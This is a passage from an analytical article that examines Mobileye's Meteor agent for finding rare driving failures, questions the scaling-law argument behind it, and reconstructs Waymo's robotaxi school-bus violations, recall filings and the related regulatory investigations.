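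That is still far from enough for a fleet. Suppose a search accepts 80% of matching clips and rejects 80% of the others. If one clip in 1,000 matches, the search returns about 250 false matches for each correct one. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) also criticizes the *RefAV* method because the language model may write a different program each time and nobody verifies it before it runs. Searching for the same description before and after a repair might then return different kinds of clip.

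A third option is to have a model describe every clip in advance and search the descriptions. *An Empirical study on LLM-based Log Retrieval for Software Engineering Metadata Management* (2025) shows how bland such descriptions can be. A model typically described a recorded test drive as a car driving on a bridge with a clear view or a clear sky, and the details changed with the wording of the prompt. A search cannot find a plank on the bridge if the description omits it.

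### Meteor, step by step

With all these tools, an engineer has to think of the query. On May 27, 2026, Mobileye announced Meteor, an agent that writes its own queries. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) explains the method, and Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) introduces it to a wider audience, along with Genario, a simulator that generates artificial driving scenes.

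Meteor searches an index of "millions of hours" of driving. If that figure counts the same thing as the 2022 one, the archive has grown at least sevenfold since then. The index holds embeddings of whole clips, single frames and single objects. A vision-language model also describes every clip in about 120 words, scores the scene's visibility, rarity and complexity, and records categories such as weather, time of day and junction type. Meteor can combine these in one search, for example to find night scenes with a rarity score above 6. Engineers can use the same index through a web page to debug the agent.

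The main worked example concerns pedestrians:

1. **Find a failure.** Meteor goes through the current model's errors on the training set.
2. **Name the class.** It proposes a cause. Here, the model seems to need a visible head, torso and legs, and gives too low a score to people whose bodies are partly hidden by an object in front, bulky clothing or the edge of the image.
3. **Write queries.** Meteor proposes "missing body parts", "partial pedestrian body", "torso visible, no legs", "feet hidden by car hood" and "draped clothing person".
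4. **Retrieve or generate variants.** It runs the queries, reorders the results and picks the most informative. If the archive has too few, Genario can generate more, and can repeat a scene at night or in rain, snow, glare or fog.
5. **Test the hypothesis.** Meteor runs the model on the chosen examples and accepts the hypothesis if the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, is significantly worse than average.
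6. **Pass it on.** The examples go into training.

In a second example, the model gives too little weight to small, low or ambiguous obstacles when they blend into the road, are far away or look unfamiliar. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also mention a motorcycle rider lying in the road, people spilling out of a bus, loose rubbish, drivable ground that looks like a hazard, hazards that look like drivable ground, double parking and an aeroplane on the road. Some of these test the driving decision as much as perception, because a car can detect a double-parked van correctly and still wait behind it for too long.

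Meteor is supposed to ignore errors that will not recur, such as one odd frame or a wrong label. Mobileye calls unrepeatable combinations of conditions "black swans" and does not try to train against them.

Mobileye has not published how many classes Meteor has named, what share of hypotheses failed the test, or any error rates from before or after training. In September, *Physical AI at Mobileye* (Mobileye, 2026) described both tools again but still gave no results.

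### Why more data might not be enough

The case for Meteor rests on an argument that simply collecting more data is too slow. In many experiments, a network's loss falls as a power of the number of training examples, *T*:

loss ∝ *T*^(−*α*)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that *α* is typically below 0.1. At 0.1, cutting the loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ takes 10²⁰ times as many examples, and cutting it to 10⁻⁶ takes 10⁴⁰ times as many.

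They attribute these exponents to the "Chinchilla" scaling law for language models, but the Chinchilla paper gives much larger ones. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula, in which *N* is the number of adjustable parameters and *D* the amount of training text:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported similarly small exponents, 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. With an exponent of 0.28, the reduction from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much data. No company could collect that much either, so Mobileye's conclusion still holds for such an extreme target, but its figure of 10⁴⁰ depends on the older exponents.

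Neither paper is about driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo used 447,000 hours of driving to train models that predict how road users will move. The loss fell as a power of the training compute, levelling off towards a floor, and failures in simulated driving fell too. Scaling therefore helps driving software on average, although the paper doesn't report how it affects particular rare scenes. For a given amount of training compute, the best model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving models need more data to capture uncommon behaviour, which fits Mobileye's description of a long tail of rare cases.

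### The signal and the noise

*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) analyses an artificial problem to explain small exponents. Nine in ten training examples belong to one common kind with two equally correct labels, like a junction where a driver could reasonably choose either lane. The rest belong to many rare kinds, each with one correct label. The *i*-th most common rare kind has a frequency *p* proportional to *i*^(−*β*), so a smaller *β* means a heavier tail.

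Each rare example pushes the relevant part of the network in the right direction. After *T* examples, these pushes add up to about *pT*. The common examples push in random directions, because their labels are random. Random pushes largely cancel out, and only a small part of each affects the relevant weights, so they add up to about √(*T*/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions of the input. The ratio of signal to noise is

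*pT* / √(*T*/*d*) = *p*√(*Td*)

For the network to learn the rare kind, this ratio must be at least about 1, which requires

*T* ≥ 1/(*dp*²)

A kind of scene that is half as common therefore needs four times as much data. To get from there to a scaling law, suppose the network has learned every kind more common than the *i*-th. The kinds it hasn't learned make up a share *ε* of the data, which is proportional to *i*^(1−*β*). Combining this with the formula for *T* gives

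*ε* ∝ *T*^(−(*β*−1)/(2*β*))

The exponent is 0.25 when *β* is 2, and exactly 0.1 when *β* is 1.25.

Noise causes only part of this slowness. Without noise, the network would still have to see a rare kind at least once, which takes about 1/*p* examples. By the same steps, the exponent would be (*β*−1)/*β*, or 0.2 when *β* is 1.25. So rarity alone lowers the exponent from the classical 1 to 0.2, and noise then halves it. Noise matters only for kinds rarer than 1/*d*. If *d* is 1,000 and a scene appears in one image in 100,000, it takes about 100,000 images to see the scene once and 10 million to learn it despite the noise.

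The assumption of two correct labels fits driving decisions much better than perception, where a question such as whether a pedestrian is standing behind a parked car has one correct answer. Perception labels contain noise, but far less than if nine images in ten had two equally likely labels. The argument is therefore strongest against end-to-end systems. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) had already described cases in which such systems need exponentially more examples than a system built from separate parts, which is the design Mobileye sells.

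Two other features make the artificial problem harder than real perception. The labels of the rare kinds are arbitrary, so learning one kind doesn't help with the next, whereas a detector that learns about bicycles on hatchbacks has probably learned something about bicycles on estate cars. Also, in the solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the neurons that recognise rare examples switch off when a common one appears. They get no updates while they are off, so the noise should fade as the network approaches the solution, but the calculation keeps it at full strength.

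They also chose *β* = 1.25 because it produces the exponent they wanted to explain, and they do not report measuring *β* from driving data. Even for text, researchers disagree about where these exponents come from. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes power laws in the data as a popular suggested cause. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses how strongly words at different distances depend on one another to predict an exponent of about 0.185 for a collection of Wikipedia text, and trained models improved at a rate consistent with that prediction.

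### Training on the worst scenario

Even if the scaling argument is too pessimistic, Mobileye's second complaint holds, because training on average loss neglects rare failures. The hypothetical numbers below show why.

| Scenario | Share of driving | Error rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0999 points |
| Half-hidden pedestrian | 0.09% | 20% | 0.018 points |
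| Motorcycle rider lying in the road | 0.01% | 60% | 0.006 points |

Ordinary traffic supplies four-fifths of the average error, although the software fails to handle the fallen rider more often than not.

An older technique, called boosting, collects the examples that a model gets wrong, gives them more weight and trains again. But a wrongly labelled image looks like a persistent failure, so boosting gives it more and more weight. Boosting also can't add examples that the training set lacks. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose "scenario boosting", which aims to minimise

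max over scenarios *s* of the average loss on *G*(*s*)

where *G*(*s*) is a supply of varied examples of scenario *s*. In the table, the maximum is 60%, so training would concentrate on the fallen rider. One bad label has little effect because the loss is an average over many examples of the same scenario.

Mobileye separates failure discovery from failure resolution. Meteor looks for the worst scenario, and ordinary training then uses a dataset in which that scenario is common. By Mobileye's formula, making a scenario ten times as common cuts the amount of training needed a hundredfold, as long as noise is the limiting factor. Tesla did much the same with bicycles mounted on cars, except that a person had to notice the problem first.

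Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua go further and call the long tail "enumerable" with the right tools. This is hard to reconcile with their mathematics. If the frequencies follow their formula with *β* = 1.25 and the list of kinds is infinite, the 5,700 most common kinds cover 90% of the tail, but covering 99% takes about 57 million. Meteor can shorten the list only by grouping many kinds under broad names.

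### Is the name the cause?

Waymo's density score only ranks objects by rarity, while Meteor proposes what the detector got wrong and why. The errors on the training set are already recorded individually, but an agent may be the first to notice a pattern among them, for example that forty involve people whose legs are not visible.

It can do so only where something else supplies the right answer. If the labelling software also missed a half-hidden pedestrian, the model's missed detection matches the label and counts as correct, so Meteor has no failure to explain. *Diagnosing the long tail* describes Meteor as searching millions of hours of driving for failures, including undetected hazards, but doesn't explain how it gets correct answers for footage that nobody has labelled. Step 5 raises the same question, because Meteor needs labels to calculate the loss on the clips it has just retrieved.

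Step 5 is also a weak test of the proposed cause. Suppose the detector misses 2% of all pedestrians and 12% of those returned by "torso visible, no legs". Meteor would accept the hypothesis. But if most of those people are far away in the dark, and the detector misses 12% of all distant pedestrians at night, the hidden legs aren't the cause. Training on the retrieved clips might still help somewhat, but distant pedestrians with visible legs would remain an unidentified problem. A better test would compare people at the same distance and in the same light, with and without visible legs. Genario could in principle produce such pairs by changing one detail at a time, though Mobileye doesn't describe using it this way.

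The selection in step 4 could also bias the result. If "most informative" means the clips that are hardest for the model, the loss will be above average whatever the hypothesis was. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make the standard even less clear by defining a reproducible error as simply a scenario that the agent can name. Errors that recur but have no obvious name, such as those caused by a faint reflection in one model of windscreen, could fail to meet that definition.

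Testing on models with known flaws is a better way to measure how often the name is right. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) used vision models built with known dependencies, such as one that recognises a car only in a city. An agent tried to identify each dependency, and its descriptions were scored by how well they predicted the model's behaviour. The agent beat simpler methods and improved when it reviewed its own conclusions, but it did worse on weaker dependencies. Mobileye could run a similar test by removing every person in draped clothing from a training set and checking whether Meteor names the gap.

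The propose-and-test loop existed before May 2026. *GH-ESD* (2025), from Apple, describes a system that generates hypotheses about groups of detection errors and checks them statistically, and it comes with a public benchmark of groups that experts defined. *VISLIX* (2025) uses language models to explain each false or missed detection by a car detector and then summarise the explanations for a whole group, and it lets a person edit the result. Mobileye's advantage is the size of its archive, which makes a query far more likely to return enough real examples to test.

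Names can also be too narrow or too broad to be useful. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of software agents outside driving, a program turned 1,244 explained failures into 536 descriptions, or about one for every two failures. In a comparison on 961 of the failures, the program split the 264 failures in one fixed category, "incomplete" work, among 163 groups. A driving team could not collect training data for hundreds of classes with two examples each. Mobileye's hypothesis about low obstacles is too broad, because almost any obstacle that a detector misses is small, low, ambiguous, distant or unfamiliar. The hypothesis about hidden legs is much better, because a set of pedestrians with hidden legs and normal detection scores would refute it.

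### What the generator cannot imagine

Artificial scenes help most where real examples are scarcest, but the generator has probably also had the fewest examples to learn from in those cases. If asked for a person in a long cloak, it might draw a fairly ordinary pedestrian in a coat, which the detector already recognises. The average loss would then be low, and Meteor would reject a correct hypothesis. The labels can also be wrong. If the generator leaves out a small plank that was requested but the label still includes it, training teaches the detector to report planks that aren't there.

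The vision-language model that describes the archive may also miss objects. It is probably far larger than the network in the car and can spend more time processing each clip, so it should detect many things that the car misses. But a grey plank on grey asphalt at 100 metres covers only a few pixels for either model, so both may miss it. In that case, the description omits the plank, and the embedding may not reflect it either.

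Training on a mix of generated and real examples need not do harm if the final test is independent. A test set drawn from *G*(*s*) would show only that the model now handles what Meteor can find and Genario can generate. A stronger test would use real scenes that Mobileye got from other sources, such as drivers' complaints, crash reports or lidar on its test cars. It would also compare Meteor's clips with an equal number chosen by engineers, as NVIDIA did with its night images. To support the claim of first discovery, Mobileye would need to publish a dated list of the classes Meteor named and mark those its engineers already knew about.

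*Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company plans to run driverless cars itself in an American city. Mobileye has mostly been a supplier, leaving carmakers to answer for the cars on the road. If it ran its own service, passengers, bystanders and NHTSA would be watching for failures that Meteor missed. Regulators may then provide some evidence of these failures that Mobileye has not.

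## Waymo, 2025 to 2026: stopped school buses

When Waymo announced Content Search in 2020, it said that faster labelling had helped its software detect school buses with children about to step onto the pavement. Five years later, its robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, as children got on and off. The buses had their own cameras, so people outside Waymo could count the violations without its logs.

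An American school bus that has stopped for children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on a hinged arm, called a stop arm. Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped while these signals are on. A robotaxi that drives past may have failed to detect the bus or its signals, which is a perception failure, or it may have detected both correctly and still decided to go.

### How the violations came to light

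Waymo submitted *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to NHTSA on December 10. In it, Waymo traces the problem to a software release dated August 20, which it deployed broadly in mid-September. The first event it links to this release happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The event did not lead to a citation. Waymo says it identified the event through "field monitoring" but doesn't explain the term.

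On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus, and a phone video of it spread widely online. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after learning of the case from a media report, under the title *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). This may not be the event in Waymo's filing, even though the dates match. The filing doesn't name a city, and NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped at first, rather than slowing to 5 miles per hour.

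The Atlanta video also led to the discovery in Austin. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, none of the school district's bus drivers had reported a problem with Waymo cars. The district reviewed its own footage only after the Atlanta incident. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had found 12 violations by late October.

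School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses have cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, software flags possible violations, the camera company's staff filter the clips, and the district's police decide whether to issue a citation. This process doesn't depend on what the Waymo car detected, whereas Waymo's own Critic may make the same mistakes as the driving software.

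In October, Waymo's engineers were also analysing what the filing calls "increased rates" of cars passing school buses with the stop arm out, and they found the cause. The phrase suggests that Waymo was already counting such events and that some had happened before the August release. NHTSA had also judged it very likely that similar incidents preceded the one in Atlanta, based on its discussions with Waymo and the fleet's mileage, which was growing by about two million miles a week.

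Philip Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo reacted only under public pressure. The published dates are not enough to tell whether he is right. Waymo's analysis and NHTSA's investigation had both begun by October, but the filing doesn't show which began first or when field monitoring detected the September event. In a letter dated December 3, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident.

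### Five violations during the update

On October 30, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The company installed it in stages between November 5 and 17. On November 5, it also told the school district in writing that certain software updates were in place.

The district concluded that the fix had failed. In a letter of November 20, Austin ISD (2025) told Waymo that its cars had committed 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week, and that five had come after Waymo's letter. In one of these, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours, about four hours each morning and afternoon, but Waymo declined.

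But the latest of the 19 violations happened on November 14, three days before Waymo finished the installation, so all five could have involved cars still running the old software. In its filing, Waymo links 12 citations to the defect, the last from November 14, and says the defect existed only in software older than the November 5 release. If both statements are correct, at least the car cited on November 14 was still running the old software.

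NHTSA also requested the software version in each car, but Waymo has not listed it. Even that information might not show whether the fix worked. Suppose Waymo updated its cars at a steady pace over the 12 days, and the five violations were equally likely to happen at any time from November 5 to 14. On average, 62.5% of the cars would still have had the old software. If the fix had no effect, the chance that all five violations involved old software would be 0.625⁵, or about 10%.

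The filing lists 12 citations, which also leaves seven of the district's 19 violations unaccounted for. Waymo may not have received some of the citations yet. Other violations may have had a different cause, since the district counts from the start of school in August and the earliest citation in the filing is from September 25.

### Violations after the update

The staged installation cannot explain what happened next, because by November 17 every affected car had the new software.

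| Date | Event | Running total in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| August to November 14, 2025 | Violations in the district's November letter | 19 |
| December 1 | A car passes a bus as students are boarding | 20 |
| December 11, 13 and 19 | Three more violations | 23 |
| January 12, 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote worker's wrong answer | 24 |
| January 14 | A car passes a bus on a special-needs route | 25, if the district counts it as a violation |

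On December 1, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief, quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The next day, Waymo's Safety Board decided to file a safety recall. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had already emailed the company on November 24 to ask whether it had a fix and would file a safety recall for it (Topka, 2025).

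The December safety recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but its remedy was the November software update, which Waymo had finished installing three weeks earlier. Koopman counts the update and the recall as two failed repairs, although both refer to the same software. The recall filing doesn't mention the violation on December 1.

In January, Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The district's count is consistent with either an improvement or no change. Excluding the Thanksgiving and winter holidays, there were a little over five weeks of school between November 17 and January 14. At the earlier average of 1.5 violations a week, the district would have recorded about eight in that time. It recorded six, and if the rate had not changed, the chance of recording six or fewer would have been about 31%.

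A more useful figure would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars passed illegally. If the cars encountered twice as many stopped buses in December as in October, the same number of violations would mean the rate per encounter had halved. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo keeps full logs, so it should be able to estimate that number for both versions of the software. The filing says only that the fix had passed "successful validation".

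### A car that thought it was in the way

In the filing, Waymo attributes the defect to two features that worked badly together:

1. A car slows or stops for a school bus.
2. The software predicts what other vehicles intend to do. With the method introduced in August, it sometimes concludes that the car is blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. An older feature makes the car move out of the way of priority vehicles, a category that includes public buses and school buses.
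4. The car drives on while the bus still has its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the prediction method changed. The update prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. Waymo does not describe the update's other school bus improvements.

If this account is complete, the errors were in predicting what the other vehicle would do and deciding how to respond, not in perception, because the car had already detected the bus and started to yield. Finding more pictures of school buses would have improved detection, which already worked. Waymo also says that the sensors its cars use to detect and avoid pedestrians kept working fully as the cars passed the buses, and that none of the incidents led to a collision.

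The filing doesn't state what the software had recognised in any particular case. As Koopman points out, a driver loading children has no reason to move the bus before closing the door and turning off the signals. Software that had recognised the signals and interpreted them correctly should therefore have predicted that the bus would stay still. Waymo's software may have recognised the signals but given them too little weight in the prediction, or it may have detected the bus but failed to identify the lights with confidence, in which case poor perception contributed to the wrong prediction. The filing implies the first explanation, because it describes a choice between moving and staying stopped for flashing lights.

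Koopman's stronger objection is that the filing covers cars that had stopped or were stopping, but many of the cars in the videos did not visibly stop or even slow down. Reporters from KXAN, a local television station, obtained the videos and made a similar observation in the NewsNation report. Some cars passed a bus's first stop arm, stopped abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second arm. The district's transportation director also told School Transportation News that some cars did not stop before reaching the bus.

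A car that brakes only when it is beside the bus may have detected the signals too late. That would be a perception failure, like the late stop-sign detections that Karpathy's team at Tesla searched for. Or the car may have detected the signals in time and changed its plan twice. A video from the bus shows only what the car did, so it can't show which of these happened. NHTSA asked for recordings synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, along with any perception data needed to explain each decision. These could show when the software detected the stop arm and how it responded.

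### Signals hidden behind the bus

Waymo gave a different explanation for the Atlanta incident. It told KXAN that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving, and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign.

NHTSA's description partly supports this. The car approached the right side of the bus from a side street, and the stop arm is on the left, so the body of the bus would have hidden it. As with Tesla's overgrown stop signs, a better detector could not have found the arm from there. But the car then drove around the front of the bus and along its whole left side, past the stop arm. The hidden signals can explain why the car started to move, but not why it kept going once it had rounded the bus.

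Two other cues indicated that the bus was loading or unloading. Students were getting off on the right side, close to the car's path, and the bus had extended its crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children from walking too close to the bus. A careful driver could infer from either cue that the red lights were probably on.

Koopman suggests that Waymo could treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading children, whatever its signals show. This would help when the bus's body blocks the view of its signals or when the software misreads them. But a car might wait behind an empty, parked bus until someone intervened. If that happened often, Waymo would need a way to tell parked buses from active ones, which would bring back the problem of reading the signals.

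### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The best-documented incident happened on January 12, 2026. On March 3, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The weather was clear and it was light out. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way, and it was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance service a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

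The car's initial response was correct. Its question suggests that the software had low confidence in its reading of the signals, although Waymo may have programmed its cars to request confirmation every time. In either case, the worker made the final mistake. The NTSB doesn't say what images the worker had or why the answer was wrong, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

Better detection would help in such a case only if it made the software confident enough to skip the question or overrule a wrong answer. Suppose Waymo's cars sent this question to workers 1,000 times a week and the workers wrongly answered "No" once in 200 times. The cars would pass five buses illegally each week, even if they had first stopped correctly every time. Waymo could reduce that number by showing workers clearer video or by requiring two people to agree before a car moves. It could also have the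 cars wait longer, since another minute makes little difference to a car that has already stopped.

A wrong answer from the worker could also make the failure harder to find in Waymo's logs, because a program that checked the car's behaviour against that answer would show that the car had followed its instructions. In this case, the bus's cameras provided independent evidence that the signals were on.

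### Two cars, seven buses and four hours

In early December 2025, the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. According to School Transportation News, Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. District staff spent four hours operating the buses as Waymo asked. Waymo called the session a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions".

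This is a simple form of targeted data collection, in which Waymo set up flashing lights in front of its sensors instead of searching its logs for them. The engineers knew when each light and stop arm was active, so they had reliable labels from the start. Using different bus models helped because their lights can vary in shape, position and flash pattern. Flashing lights are also harder to recognise than steady ones because a single camera frame may capture them when they are off.

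The session suggests that Waymo thought its software could read the buses' signals better. Waymo would have had little reason to record light patterns if the only fault had been that the software gave too much priority to moving out of the way. But Waymo may have agreed to the session partly to reassure the district.

The transportation director complained that Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" afterwards. FOX 7 Austin gives dates for four between December 11 and January 12. In mid-January, Waymo said it was still reviewing what it had learned, so the cars involved had probably not received software based on the recordings. These violations therefore don't show that training on the new data failed.

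Those parking-lot recordings could have solved only part of the problem, even if the detector had learned everything in them. A parking lot can provide many views of a flashing light, but it is a poor place to test how the software predicts what a bus will do in traffic. The recordings also could not have prevented a remote worker from giving the wrong answer. Waymo needed to sort the violations by cause before deciding which data to collect, and it has not published such a breakdown.

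### Are the robotaxis better than human drivers?

When Waymo announced the safety recall, it said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but it gave no rate for either group (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*). Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, told The Robot Report that Waymo had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That would be an important safety benefit, but it doesn't measure how often the cars obey a school bus's signals.

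By January, Waymo's wording was weaker. The company said it was "invested in demonstrating" better performance than human drivers around school buses. Koopman notes that Waymo was stating an intent, not claiming to have achieved it.

Human drivers break the law too. The district issued more than 7,000 citations between August and January, and only 24 were for Waymo cars. On January 12, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, including one Waymo car. Four of the others passed while the Waymo car was still waiting.

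Koopman estimates that Waymo had 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 violations amount to 12 per 100 cars, compared with about one per 100 human drivers. But a robotaxi travels much farther than a private car. In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that Waymo had 2,000 cars, which would mean each drove about 1,000 miles a week. If the fleet already had the 3,067 vehicles in the safety recall, the average would be about 650 miles. An American who drives 12,000 miles a year covers about 230 miles a week. Adjusting for mileage would reduce Koopman's twelvefold gap to roughly three- or fourfold.

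That is still an unfavourable result for Waymo, but the estimate is very rough. Robotaxis may drive many of their miles late at night, when no school buses are running, which would make Waymo's rate per bus encountered worse than this estimate suggests. But its cars may also spend more of the day on busy city streets with frequent bus stops, which would have the opposite effect. Comparing violations per encounter would avoid both problems, but it would require counting the human drivers who stopped as well as those who didn't.

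The district also looks at repeat offenders. About 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Waymo's fleet did much worse by this measure. The measure is harsh on a fleet of 200 cars, but it is partly fair because the cars share software, so Waymo can use one car's mistake to correct all of them.

### The 2026 recall query

The NTSB began its own investigation on January 23, 2026 (Education Week, 2026). NHTSA followed on November 6 with a "recall query", which examines whether an earlier safety recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo completed the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*,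 2026). The agency will also investigate what caused the later incidents.

This suggests many more violations than the public record contains. Austin's 19 violations and the Atlanta incident came before November 17, 2025. If NHTSA counted all 20, at least 21 incidents would have to come after that date to make up a majority. The district and the NTSB had identified only six later incidents by mid-January, so at least 15 others would have to come from later months or other cities.

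The true number may be smaller, because NHTSA might not have counted all the Austin violations. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency lists eight citations from the district in its summary and keeps the total confidential. NHTSA also uses a broader definition than the district. Its December 2025 letter includes cars passing a bus that is only beginning to extend its stop arm.

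The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months, and the period after the update lasted nearly a year. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and then three a month over eight months of school, 24 of the 44 incidents would have come after the update, although the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. NHTSA's statement shows that the violations continued, but measuring any improvement would require the confidential count and the number of encounters.

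Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, a claim that *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports. If the claim is correct, luck can't explain the lack of citations. After the November update, Austin recorded about one violation per week of school. There were about 20 weeks of school between the start of April and early November, so at that rate the district alone would have issued about 20 more citations.

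Something therefore probably changed after the winter, but Waymo's statement doesn't identify it. The company may have improved the software, given its remote workers better instructions or kept its cars away from buses. If it routed its cars around bus stops, the citations would stop even if the software still misread the signals.

A lack of citations also doesn't prove a lack of violations, because police can issue a citation only if a camera or a witness records the car, and many school districts may not have cameras on every bus. The September 22 event, which Waymo considers the first known case of the defect, produced no citation. In late November 2026, Waymo filed another safety recall because its cars also failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

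## Waymo's safety recalls: how other failures came to light

Cameras outside Waymo's control exposed the school bus violations. For most of the company's other serious failures, the best public evidence is the defect report it must file under Part 573. The report must include a dated chronology of the main events that led the manufacturer to conclude that a safety defect existed.

The reports still have gaps. The filing deadline runs from the day the company decides it has a safety defect, which may be long after the first incident. The manufacturer also writes the account. NHTSA does check the reports for missing information, and it told Waymo to amend one on flooded roads that did not describe a final remedy. But in that report and in those on a towed pickup, a utility pole, chains and gates, and freeway construction, the field for the cause of the defect is blank or marked "NR", for "not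 reported", so readers have to infer the cause from the description of the defect.

### A pickup facing the wrong way

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where a Waymo car came up behind and hit it at low relative speed. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

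Waymo described the defect to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). A towed vehicle normally follows the one in front, but this pickup's rearmost wheels were turned sharply, so it stayed at an angle and out of line with the tow truck. Waymo says its software may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. On this account, the cars detected the pickup, and the error was in predicting its path. Waymo doesn't say what path the software predicted, but it may have predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck and clear the lane.

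Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had made a similar mistake that March, when one of its cars ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise said its software had wrongly predicted how the bus would move, and it filed a safety recall for 300 vehicles. In both cases, the software had to predict how two connected bodies would move. After the bus crash, Waymo could have searched its logs for other vehicles whose rear did not follow the front. Neither Waymo's filing nor its blog post on the pickup mentions such a search.

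Waymo calls the pickup's configuration exceptionally rare, and the second collision doesn't weaken that claim, because both cars encountered the same pickup. The only two cars known to have come up behind it both hit it, which suggests that the software failed often in such scenes. The recalled systems date back to March 2022, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed for a long time because the scene had not come up.

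Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and finished on January 12, 2024. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo says it told the Phoenix police and the state's public safety department on the day of the collisions, and NHTSA four days later. It decided to file a safety recall only after several more conversations with the agency. The filing gives the date of this decision as February 7, 2023, but the year is evidently a mistake for 2024, since the collisions happened ten months after the date given.

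### A pole with a low damage score

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision to happen:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
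- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- The car had no other object nearby to react to and avoid.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. A car needs such an estimate to avoid braking for every plastic bag. If this interpretation is right, the car detected the pole but misjudged what kind of object it was, which makes this a perception failure. Even then, the map should have kept the car away from the pole.

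Combinations like this are hard to anticipate. If each of the four conditions held independently in one pullover in 20, all four would coincide only once in 160,000 pullovers. The conditions are not really independent, though, because in an alley with a pole in the roadway and an incomplete map, the first condition holds every time a car visits.

Waymo started fixing the map on the day of the collision and began installing corrected software eight days later. By June 6, every affected car had both updates.

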